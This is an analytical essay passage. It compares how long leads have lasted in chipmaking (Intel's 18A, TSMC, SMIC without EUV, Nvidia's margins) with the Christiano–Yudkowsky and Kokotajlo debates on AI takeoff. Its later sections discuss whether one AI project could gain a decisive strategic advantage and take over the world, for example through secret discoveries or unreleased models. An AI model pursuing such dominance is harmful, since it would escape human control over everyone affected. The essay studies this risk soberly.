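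Intel's 18A has two new features, gate-all-around transistors and back-side power delivery. Chips normally carry power and signals in the same layers of wiring above the transistors, where they compete for space. Intel builds the transistors and signal wires first, bonds the wafer face down to another one, grinds away most of the silicon on the back and puts the power wires there. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology*, moving the power wires increases density by 8 to 10%, out of a total gain of 30% over Intel 3. TSMC planned its own version, which connects more directly to the transistor, for the second half of 2026.

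Before combining two large changes in 18A, Intel tried each one separately on internal processes, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A production starts before TSMC’s competing N2 tech* reports. This reduced the risk of repeating its mistake at 10 nm, because engineers had some idea which change was responsible when a chip failed. The first 18A processors, called Panther Lake, were still slightly late. Intel delivered three models by the end of 2025 and formally launched the range in January 2026.

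### What the recovery cost

From 2024 Intel reported its factories as a separate business, which exposed their losses and gave its chip designers a reason to stop asking for expensive rush orders. Gelsinger left in December 2024. Lip-Bu Tan, who took over in March 2025, cut jobs and building projects. Demand then boomed. James (2026) notes in *Intel's fab roadmap examined* that Intel cancelled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity.

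Intel's factories lost $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, $348 million less than in the first, according to Tan and Zinsner (2026), in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*. They lost another $1.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, bringing the nine-month total to about $6.4 billion. Intel also expected to spend more than $20 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, and its total spending on them in the United States since 2021 was approaching $100 billion.

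Few companies could have raised as much money as Intel. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about a tenth of the company for $8.9 billion, mostly using grants it had already promised Intel. SoftBank invested another $2 billion and Nvidia $5 billion. Intel then sold $23 billion of new shares to the public (Blackwood 2026, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*). GlobalFoundries had no such backing when it stopped developing leading-edge processes in 2018.

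### Yields and outside customers

Intel also needs customers for its foundry, and many of them want much larger chips than Panther Lake. If defects land at random,

yield = e^(−defects per area × chip area)

where e is about 2.718. The part of Panther Lake that Intel makes on 18A covers 100 to 110 mm², while large AI chips reach about 800 mm².

| Defects per cm² | 105 mm² chip | 400 mm² chip | 800 mm² chip |
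|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 66% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 45% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 67% | 45% |

Intel reported 0.4 defects per square centimetre for 18A in the third quarter of 2024, and fewer after that. In November 2026 Tan gave 18A's yield as 70%, without naming the measure (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). That is hardly better than the 66% in the table's first row for a chip the size of Panther Lake's, although defects had been falling for two years. Tan's figure therefore probably also counts as failures the chips that work but are too slow or use too much power. Such chips were a problem in early 2025, when both kinds of yield were low and unpredictable (Tom's Hardware, *Intel CEO recognizes its 18A node for external customers*).

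Progress since then has been quick. In May 2026 Tan said yields were improving by 7 to 8% a month, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026). Intel also says it has cut the cost of its main Panther Lake model by about half since January.

Customers have come more slowly. In 2024 Intel expected the first outside company to finish an 18A design in the first half of 2025. Tan at first wanted to keep the process mostly for Intel's own chips and offer outsiders its successor, 14A, but he changed his mind as yields rose. On 18 November 2026 he announced the "first customer" without naming it. The customer will use 18A-P, an improved version that entered risk production (small trial batches) in June. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it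 would use 18A-P, and Intel did not explain the difference. Outside customers brought in $293 million in the second quarter, 5% of the foundry's revenue, and nearly all the rest came from Intel itself.

### The forecast for 14A

In September 2026 Naga Chandrasekaran, who runs Intel's factories, reportedly predicted that Intel's 14A process would perform within 5% of TSMC's competing A14. This is Intel's own forecast for a process it doesn't yet sell. 金融界's *英特尔代工总经理被曝预计，Intel 14A与台积电A14性能差距在5%以内* (2026) traces it to an image on X that supposedly shows a note by the investment bank KeyBanc. The forecast doesn't specify which process would be ahead.

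The two companies' promises allow a rough check. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Intel 14A* (2026), 14A should be 15 to 20% faster than 18A at the same power, and A14 should be 10 to 15% faster than N2. If 18A and N2 are equally fast now, 14A will be level with A14 or up to 9% ahead. If 14A ends up 5% behind, 18A must be 5 to 13% slower than N2 today. The KeyBanc note supports the second case, since it places 18A between TSMC's N3 and an improved N2.

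Independent assessments of 18A disagree. TechInsights put Intel ahead in *Intel’s Panther Lake Reclaims Process Leadership with 18A Node* (2026). Tom's Hardware thought Intel had only caught up, partly because TSMC's N2 is denser. In *Intel expects 14A to be 'within 5%' the performance of TSMC's A14*, Shilov (2026) called Intel's forecast conservative and thought it conflicted with 18A's lead in clock speed. Panther Lake reaches 5.10 GHz, against 4.78 GHz for Apple's M6 on N2. But clock speed depends on the processor's design as well as the process, and Apple has long preferred slower clocks to save power. On this evidence, Intel is close to TSMC in speed but probably not clearly ahead.

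Intel plans to start risk production of 14A in the second half of 2027 and high-volume production in 2028, when TSMC plans to introduce A14. TechNews' *英特爾先進製程傳報捷，Intel 18A 製程良率提升，Intel 14A 估 2029 年量產* (2026) reports that the research firm BlueFin does not expect 14A until 2029. Intel says 14A has fewer defects than 18A had at the same stage. *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) describes a similar comparison by TSMC between A14 and N2. Because each company is comparing its new process with its own earlier one, these claims don't show whether either is gaining on the other.

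Eight large chip buyers, including Apple and Nvidia, are reportedly evaluating 14A (TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026)), but Intel named no high-volume outside customer in its October results. KeyBanc estimates in its note that the foundry needs outside orders for about 40,000 wafers a month to break even by the end of 2027. Intel's total 18A capacity is close to 30,000 wafers a month.

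### SMIC without EUV

SMIC, China's largest foundry, ordered an EUV machine in 2018, but the Dutch government never let ASML deliver it. In July 2022 TechInsights found that a bitcoin-mining chip on sale since 2021 was made with a 7 nm SMIC process, which it thought closely resembled TSMC's. The processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, a much harder chip to make, followed in August 2023. Huawei had sold phones with 7 nm chips from TSMC five years earlier.

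TSMC's original 7 nm process did not use EUV either, so SMIC's lack of an EUV machine does not explain those five years. SMIC could buy the immersion machines it needed and see that the method worked. One of its two chief executives, Liang Mong-song, had been a senior engineer at TSMC and Samsung. SMIC still had to learn to run the process, as Samsung did with its new transistor.

The lack of EUV matters more at 5 nm than at 7 nm. Two passes of spacer patterning can print lines fine enough for a 5 nm process, but the extra passes raise costs and lower yield. In December 2025 TechInsights examined a new Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's next process and found that the process was denser than SMIC's 7 nm process but still much less dense than the 5 nm processes TSMC and Samsung had introduced in 2020.

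The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for its 7 nm and 5 nm processes and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. If a wafer costs 45% more and gives a third as many good chips, each good chip costs more than four times as much (1.45 × 3 = 4.35). These figures came from unnamed industry sources, and SMIC has probably improved since. A year later the newspaper put the yield of Huawei's largest AI chips at close to 40%, up from 20%. A company that can't buy elsewhere may pay such prices, especially with government support, but SMIC could hardly sell these chips to a customer free to choose TSMC.

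SMIC is also trying to increase density without finer lines. In July 2026 TechInsights was analysing a new SMIC technique called logic folding, and it considers heat an especially serious problem for this technique. The name suggests that SMIC places part of a circuit on top of the rest. That would fit more transistors into each square millimetre of chip area, but heat would escape less easily from the lower ones.

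### Export controls

All of TSMC's other rivals can buy EUV machines, so part of SMIC's lag results from a political decision. After the Dutch government blocked the EUV order, the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in September 2020 and restricted sales to SMIC that December. In October 2022 it extended the restrictions to equipment for advanced logic chips throughout China, and barred Americans from helping to make them there. The Netherlands began requiring licences for the better immersion machines in September 2023.

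SMIC was already far behind TSMC before the controls took full effect. It began making FinFET chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC. Its lag was five years for 7 nm phone processors and more than five for 5 nm density, and the 5 nm lag was still growing at the end of 2025. By this crude measure, the controls had delayed SMIC by a year or two by then, and the delay should grow with each generation that needs more EUV.

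The export controls took effect slowly because Chinese companies bought machines while they still could. In the second quarter of 2024, China accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales. The immersion machines they bought can stay in use for many years, but ASML's engineers have to maintain them, so governments can also restrict that maintenance.

There is a good argument that the controls will eventually shorten the lead. Huawei used to give its best orders to TSMC and now has to give them to SMIC, which gains the experience and the revenue. Chinese toolmakers, which could rarely persuade a factory to try an unproven machine when ASML's was available, now have customers with no alternative. But if Chinese companies can't build a competitive EUV machine, SMIC's costs will keep rising faster than TSMC's, even with more orders and more experience with immersion machines. A lead that depends on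 export controls, unlike one that rests on know-how, could also shrink quickly if a government lifted them.

### Building another EUV machine

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine, which filled most of a factory floor, produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Former ASML engineers had helped build it, and Huawei coordinated the companies and institutes involved. The government wanted the machine to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

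ASML delivered its first full-size test machines to two research centres in 2006, 13 years before EUV-made chips reached phones. At that speed, a prototype finished in 2025 would lead to volume production in 2038. The Chinese team should be faster because it already knows which approach works, which ASML had to find out, and can study parts from older machines. However, ASML could buy its mirrors from Zeiss, and according to Reuters, precision optics were the Chinese project's main difficulty.

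The light source may be less of an obstacle. In 2025 a Shanghai group led by Lin Nan, who used to work on light sources at ASML, reported a laboratory experiment that turned 3.42% of a laser's energy into EUV light, using a smaller kind of laser than ASML does. That is more than half of what commercial sources achieve, but commercial sources also have to run day and night in a factory.

China also had no established immersion machine of its own. According to the Financial Times, SMIC was testing one from a Shanghai company in September 2025, 18 years after ASML shipped its machine with an aperture of 1.35. Progress on the immersion machine is probably the better guide to when a Chinese EUV machine will be ready for a factory, because the two need many of the same stages, sensors and control systems.

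### Stamps and new light sources

After giving up on EUV, Canon turned to nanoimprint, which forms the pattern without projecting an image. Its machine puts droplets of resist on the wafer, presses a patterned stamp into them and hardens the resist with ultraviolet light. Because no lens forms the pattern, the Rayleigh criterion does not apply, and the lines can be as fine as those on the stamp. Canon bought the American company that developed the technique in 2014 and put a machine on sale in October 2023. Canon says the machine can print 14 nm lines, fine enough for a 5 nm process, and costs far less than an EUV machine.

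The drawback is that the stamp touches the wafer, as the mask did in contact aligners half a century ago. A particle caught between them can damage the stamp, which then prints the same fault repeatedly. The stamp's pattern must also be as fine as the finished one, whereas the pattern on an EUV mask is four times larger. In September 2024 Canon shipped a machine to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium. In December 2025 Dai Nippon Printing, which makes the stamps, announced a stamp with 10 nm lines and planned to mass-produce it from 2027. These are useful steps, but neither shows that a chipmaker can get good yields from the machine in logic production. Memory chips are a more likely first use, because they contain spare cells that can replace faulty ones.

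Two American start-ups want to make the light with particle accelerators. xLight, whose executive chairman is Gelsinger, plans to replace the tin droplets with a free-electron laser, in which magnets make a beam of fast electrons give off light. One such laser could feed several ASML machines. In December 2025 the US government agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, which aimed to expose its first wafers in 2028. If xLight succeeds, ASML's machines will be more productive, but chipmakers still won't have a second supplier.

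Substrate, by contrast, wants to replace ASML's machine and eventually run its own factories. It announced itself in October 2025 with $100 million from investors and images of fine patterns that it had printed with X-rays. Canon had already tried X-rays and given up. Good images are also little evidence of speed, alignment or yield.

### How long each lead has lasted

Followers that could buy the same tools have matched individual technologies in about one to four years. Overall leadership has been harder to regain, because TSMC had advanced further each time. Followers that had to work without the best tool, or build their own, have taken five years or more.

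| Lead | Leader | Follower | How long it lasted | Closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin transistors | Intel, late 2011 | Samsung and TSMC, 2015 | about 3.5 years | yes |
| Density of TSMC's 7 nm | TSMC, April 2018 | Intel, June 2019 | 14 months | yes, but TSMC pulled ahead again in 2020 |
| EUV in volume production | Samsung and TSMC, 2019 | Intel, 2023 | 4 years | yes |
| Gate-all-around transistors | Samsung, June 2022 | Intel and TSMC, late 2025 | about 3.5 years | yes |
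| Highest density in production | TSMC, 2020 | Intel and Samsung | 6 years so far | no |
| 7 nm phone processors | TSMC, 2018 | SMIC, 2023 | 5 years | yes, at higher cost |
| Density of TSMC's 5 nm | TSMC, 2020 | SMIC, not by December 2025 | more than 5 years | no |
| Chips made on own EUV machines | ASML, 2019 | Chinese project, aiming for 2028 | at least 9 years, if it meets its target | no |
| Printing as fine as EUV in logic production | ASML, 2019 | Canon, research machine in 2024 | more than 5 years | no |

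## What the case shows about leads in AI

In September 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed online about whether AI would become powerful gradually, with several developers close together, or whether one system might suddenly pull far ahead of the rest. Both used semiconductors as an example of steady progress under heavy investment (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky granted that beating TSMC to a chip with 50% better transistors is "legitimately hard". Christiano agreed that it is hard to pull ahead in an industry that invests hundreds of billions, "though could still happen". The next day Yudkowsky added that even with such steady progress, "TSMC does have a bit of an unshared advantage right now", and that Intel had one before.

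### Why Christiano expects close competition

Christiano had set out the case for gradual progress in the 2018 post *Arguments about fast takeoff*. He argued that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI than the AI itself, and that the worse version would have almost as large an effect. Weaker systems should therefore transform the world before the most powerful one exists. From this he made a testable forecast that the economy will double within some four-year period before it doubles within any one-year period. He thought history mostly supported the argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

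The argument assumes that investors notice opportunities for profit. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone can raise $10 billion to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, $5 billion would have bought a weaker AI that could transform the economy, and its owner would have earned enormous profits for those six months. A rival could also have used a weaker system to gain a military advantage and seize the leader's project before it was finished. A developer can get far ahead only if everyone else has overlooked these opportunities.

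Christiano thinks this happens mainly in neglected fields. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, improved so quickly because a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers. He argued that nobody could repeat that in an industry that had already spent trillions on research.

He also discounted TSMC's lead, arguing that getting ahead of TSMC was worth so little compared with the sums he expected in AI that nobody cared much about doing it. That argument was more convincing in 2021 than it is now, because TSMC's profits have grown enormously and Intel has spent tens of billions of dollars trying to catch up.

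The rising cost of factories drove all but three chipmakers from the leading edge, which also gives reason to doubt that more investment brings closer competition.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Christiano's argument depends on investors being able to see which path leads to powerful AI, which Yudkowsky doubts. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets" for things that people could find out but few know. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane, and physicists built their first nuclear reactor, while most research money in transport and weapons went elsewhere. Yudkowsky's other examples include AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Someone might similarly spend $1 billion on the right approach to AI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it.

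Chipmakers have long published roadmaps. Yudkowsky cited TSMC and Intel to show that a company can be ahead even when everyone knows where the technology is heading. He could have gone further, because chipmaking has had secrets too, such as the accidental discovery behind Intel's strained silicon.

Yudkowsky also argues that a gradual cause can have an abrupt effect. In a nuclear reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If every generation of neutrons is k times as large as the last, then

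neutrons after n generations = starting number × kⁿ

If k is 0.999, the number falls to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value after 10,000 generations, but if k is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky expects a similar change when AI systems become good enough at improving AI.

Christiano replies that a slower version would come first. If one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month and would already have set off the explosion. This is a good reply if developers use every system as soon as it is useful, but it is weaker if they hold back or do not realise what a system can do.

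### Does smooth progress keep firms level?

The chip record shows that one firm can get far ahead of its rivals even when the industry progresses smoothly. When Yudkowsky made his remark, TSMC's best process was 1.4 times as dense as Intel's. By the end of 2022 it was twice as dense, and this was not visible in the industry trend.

Christiano's actual claim, which did not rule out leads, holds up fairly well. TSMC's own density rose slightly more slowly than Moore's law, and the gap between the companies opened because Intel stalled. Intel's earlier lead fits his view less well. With fin transistors, Intel got about three and a half years ahead of companies that were also investing heavily, mainly because it committed to the design sooner.

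A smooth chart of the best AI models therefore can't show how close the second-best developer is. But a gap can open more quickly when progress is faster. At the old pace of Moore's law, a chipmaker that stood still for a year fell behind by a factor of 1.4. If some measure of AI ability doubled every six months (an invented rate), a developer that stood still for a year would fall behind by a factor of four.

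### Does it rule out sudden leaps?

The record is more favourable to Christiano on leaps. No chipmaker rose far above the trend, and Intel finished three years late when it tried to do so with its 10 nm process. Carl Shulman, another researcher, also sided with Christiano in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. He cited AI Impacts, a project that had searched the history of technology for large jumps. Nuclear weapons were an extreme case even among the jumps it found, and Shulman found progress in computer hardware and software much more continuous.

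A smooth trend shows only that nobody has made a sudden large advance so far. Whether to expect the same in AI depends on the reason. In chipmaking, a large part of the reason is that every company depends on the same suppliers. An AI developer depends on suppliers for its chips, but it can change how it trains a model without waiting for any of them. The chip record is therefore better evidence about the computing power available to AI developers than about their methods.

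Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the measure. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives an invented example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 earns it a paper in a minor journal, and going from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the growth rate is the same. Intel's 10 nm process followed a similar pattern. Engineers improved its yield little by little for years, but the process had almost no commercial use until enough chips worked.

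Yudkowsky's main evidence for a leap comes from evolution. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano calls this the best argument against his own view but thinks it is weak, because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies will design AI to be useful. Chip history can't settle this dispute, since nobody has found a transistor density at which chips start to do a wholly different kind of thing.

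### Nvidia's markup

Christiano also made a forecast about Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that can be checked against five years of results. He said that Nvidia sold its graphics processors at a "10x markup" because of its lead, and he expected competition to erode this markup. In his view, Google had already caught up quickly with its own AI chips. Nvidia's lead had not been worth much in the past because the company had sold few chips for uses other than games, so rivals had had little reason to challenge it. Shulman also thought that other producers might displace Nvidia.

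The average markup follows from Nvidia's gross margin:

price ÷ production cost = 1 / (1 − gross margin)

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue | Gross margin | Price ÷ production cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $18.1 billion | 75% | 4.0 |
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% | 3.9 |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% | 3.8 |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | 4.0 |

The first row, an adjusted margin, comes from Morningstar's *Nvidia earnings predictably outstanding results; strong forward guidance*. The next two are from NVIDIA (2025) and the last is from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The table omits the quarter to April 2025, when a charge of about $4.5 billion on H20 chips, which were made for China, cut the margin to 60.5%. The margin recovered to 72.4% in the next quarter and reached 75.0% a year later, according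 to NVIDIA (2026).

Christiano was right that the sums would become much bigger. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose more than sixfold in three years, which gave rivals a strong reason to compete, but the markup was about the same at the end as at the start. His forecast has been wrong so far, but it could still come true because he set no deadline, as Yudkowsky noticed at the time.

The company-wide margin may hide a decline in the margin on data-centre products, which include the AI chips. These products grew from 80% to 93% of revenue between October 2023 and October 2026. If Nvidia's other products earned a margin of 55% throughout (an invented figure), the price of data-centre products fell from 5.0 to 4.2 times their production cost. Nvidia also expects a margin of only 71 to 72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which would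 mean prices of about 3.5 times cost. Either competition or higher production costs could explain that drop. Christiano had expected the underlying silicon to become more expensive, and TSMC is now raising its prices.

His mistake was probably to treat a technical lead and a markup as the same thing. A good rival chip lowers Nvidia's prices only if customers can buy enough of it, and a rival that relies on TSMC has to compete with Nvidia for space in the same full factories. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, secwatch.observer reports, so it has already claimed much of the future output. Software written for Nvidia's chips also makes switching harder, as software written for Intel's processors did.

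### Can gradual progress still let one project dominate?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. No chipmaker has come near one, but this is weak evidence about AI. Better transistors make faster computers, which a company can sell but can't use to coerce anyone. Customers, suppliers and governments also limited what Intel, TSMC and ASML could do with their leads.

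Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture of gradual progress but argued that one project might still be able to take over the world. Christiano had compared the future to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo claimed that a great power with a 30-year lead during the industrial era could have conquered everyone else. New types of warship, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then, and at 100 times the speed about four months would be enough.

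Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies, so Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would gain such an advantage, even if progress was gradual.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to argue that a project can extend its lead without out-researching the rest of the world. In the model, every project can use all published discoveries and also keeps some of its own discoveries secret. Suppose the world has published 1,000 discoveries, the leader has 50 secret ones, and each of ten rivals has 30. The rivals have 300 secret discoveries in total, but each can use only 1,030 discoveries, while the leader can use 1,050. The leader also progresses slightly faster, so its lead in discoveries grows.

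Kokotajlo thought rivals would find it harder to pool their secrets than to form a trade bloc, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would be another project that might gain the advantage. He also thought spies might not close the gap in time. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still built its bomb four years after the United States.

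### The flaw Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo later withdrew the main argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time.

Suppose the world makes 10 discoveries a year. A project with a three-year lead has 30 that its rival lacks, and one with a 30-year lead would have 300. If progress becomes 10 times as fast, the world makes 100 discoveries a year, and the project needs a lead of only three years to dominate. But a three-year lead now means 300 discoveries, and the project still has only about 30, which is a lead of less than four months. To dominate, it must keep ten times as many discoveries to itself as before, which is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

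*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares the projects to two identical cars that speed up on a motorway ramp, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The lead in time likewise stays constant if each project keeps all its discoveries to itself. Published research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. It hardly changes the distance between them, but the second car covers that distance much sooner, so the lead in time shrinks.

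Shared suppliers, published research and engineers who change jobs help all chipmakers advance. Because progress in chips has slowed, TSMC's advantage in density now amounts to a longer lead in time than it would have at the old pace.

A commenter on the review asked whether dominance might depend on the number of extra discoveries rather than the lead in time. The original argument would still fail, because the project in the example needs 300 discoveries that its rival lacks and has about 30, however one measures the lead.

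Kokotajlo did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano had accepted that a major world power might pull ahead and win a war easily, so they disagreed mostly about companies. Kokotajlo thought a company might gain control of the American government through lobbying and activism made far more effective by its technology, rather than by fighting it.

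### Suppliers would trade with the laggard too

An AI leader would still need chips, and therefore TSMC and ASML. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leading country in AI could dominate through economic growth alone. If AI can do most work, a country can turn its output into more workers, so larger economies would grow faster and the largest might eventually produce nearly everything. But countries trade, so a leader with a quarter of world output would grow more slowly than a bloc of all the others. To outgrow them, it would need more than half. Stopping trade would also hurt the leader, because no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips.

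ASML and TSMC could also sell to the developer in second place. If the leader's AI helped ASML design a better lithography machine, ASML would want to sell it to every chipmaker, and chips made on it would reach the leader's rivals. Similarly, Intel did the most to fund EUV lithography, but its competitors used it first.

The leader could ask ASML for exclusive access, but it would have to pay for all the sales ASML gave up. If the second developer were only six months behind, ASML could refuse the leader's offer and wait. The leader might try to steal ASML's designs or hire its suppliers, but it would also need parts from ASML's thousands of suppliers, some of which already can't make them fast enough.

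This reply works best if an AI lead takes years to become decisive. A new lithography machine takes many months after delivery to produce a finished chip. A leader that already had enough chips and could turn a six-month lead into dominance within those six months would have little need to bargain with ASML.

Forethought doubts that a leader could keep its technology to itself for long. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, and much of the new manufacturing would happen in existing factories in countries such as Germany. Forethought concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow everyone else, but only with a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying. It thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still finds it "strikingly plausible".

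### Copying a model and copying a factory

A trained AI model is a set of files, so anyone who steals them and has enough suitable chips can run the model the same day. A chipmaker that stole the complete instructions for TSMC's 2 nm process would still need the machines, a factory and probably years of work on yields. Samsung still had trouble with yield after making gate-all-around transistors for four years.

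Ideas about AI also spread without theft. OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a graph showing that it performed better when it used more computing per answer. Forethought thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. A competitor can also train its own model on the answers of any model it can pay to use. Followers in AI should therefore catch up faster than chipmakers with access to the same tools, which have usually taken one to four years.

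An AI developer that falls behind may also recover faster than a chipmaker. When a change to Intel's process failed, engineers usually had to wait weeks for new wafers before they could test another. AI researchers can test many ideas on small models within days, although the largest training runs take much longer. The long delays that caused the biggest gaps between chipmakers may therefore be less common in AI.

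But an AI leader can also use an improvement sooner than a leading chipmaker can. TSMC must equip factories before it can sell many chips from a new process, whereas an AI company can run a better model on all of its existing computers at once.

Leaks might become rarer too, if AI systems take over the research. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that no human would then have the important knowledge, so rivals would have nobody to bribe or hire. Engineers with experience at TSMC and ASML have helped Chinese companies a great deal, so the loss of this route would matter. Thieves could still try to steal the model's files, though the commenter expects the leader's AI to be good at preventing cyberattacks. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

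### Leads that feed on themselves

TSMC's best process does little to speed up TSMC's own research. Faster chips help engineers run simulations, but TSMC sells those chips to customers, and Intel's engineers can buy computers that contain them. An AI developer can use its best model for its own research before selling it.

Years before his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky also argued, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that transistor density doubled at the pace it did partly because humans were doing the research. Researchers who thought a million times as fast would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and would probably not need another year and a half to double the density. If thinking were all that mattered, they would need 47 seconds. But a wafer would still take weeks to pass through the factory, so this kind of feedback would help chip research much less than it might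 help software.

Christiano expects AI to speed up AI research as well, but smoothly. In one of his illustrations, the whole field doubles its speed, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. Even smooth acceleration can widen the gap between two developers. The table shows how far ahead a leader would be if its only rival followed the same path three months later.

| Time in which ability doubles | Leader's ability ÷ follower's |
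|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 2 |
| 1.5 months | 4 |

Neither developer in this example leaps ahead or stalls, and a chart of the best system would curve upward smoothly. The table assumes that the lead stays at three months. As Kokotajlo realised, the lead would shrink if both developers relied mostly on published research or on tools that anyone could buy. A growing lead of this kind therefore depends on how much of the acceleration comes from the leader's secret work. In chipmaking, much of the progress has come from shared equipment.

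### Unreleased models

Outsiders can follow the race between chipmakers fairly well. They can buy a chip, cut it open and measure the transistors. A company gains little by hiding a finished process, because the process earns nothing until customers have the chips. Even Intel's long trouble with its 10 nm process became public, since the company had promised products and could not deliver them.

An AI developer can keep its best model private and still benefit from it by using it to write code or run experiments. Yudkowsky expects the most advanced prototypes to be far ahead of anything on the market. Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies receiving so much money that they no longer needed customers, and then going "quiet". A chart of released models could then rise smoothly, or even flatten, while one company moved further ahead.

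Measured gaps between AI developers in 2026 have the same limitation when they compare models on the market. Release dates can mislead. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released its own. If a leader waits six months before releasing a model and a follower waits one, a four-month gap between the releases means a nine-month gap between the finished models. Test scores can also hide a gap, because two developers look level once both get nearly everything right. Yudkowsky wondered whether a rating based only on contests between the few best systems would still measure the same ability, and Christiano agreed that this was a serious problem.
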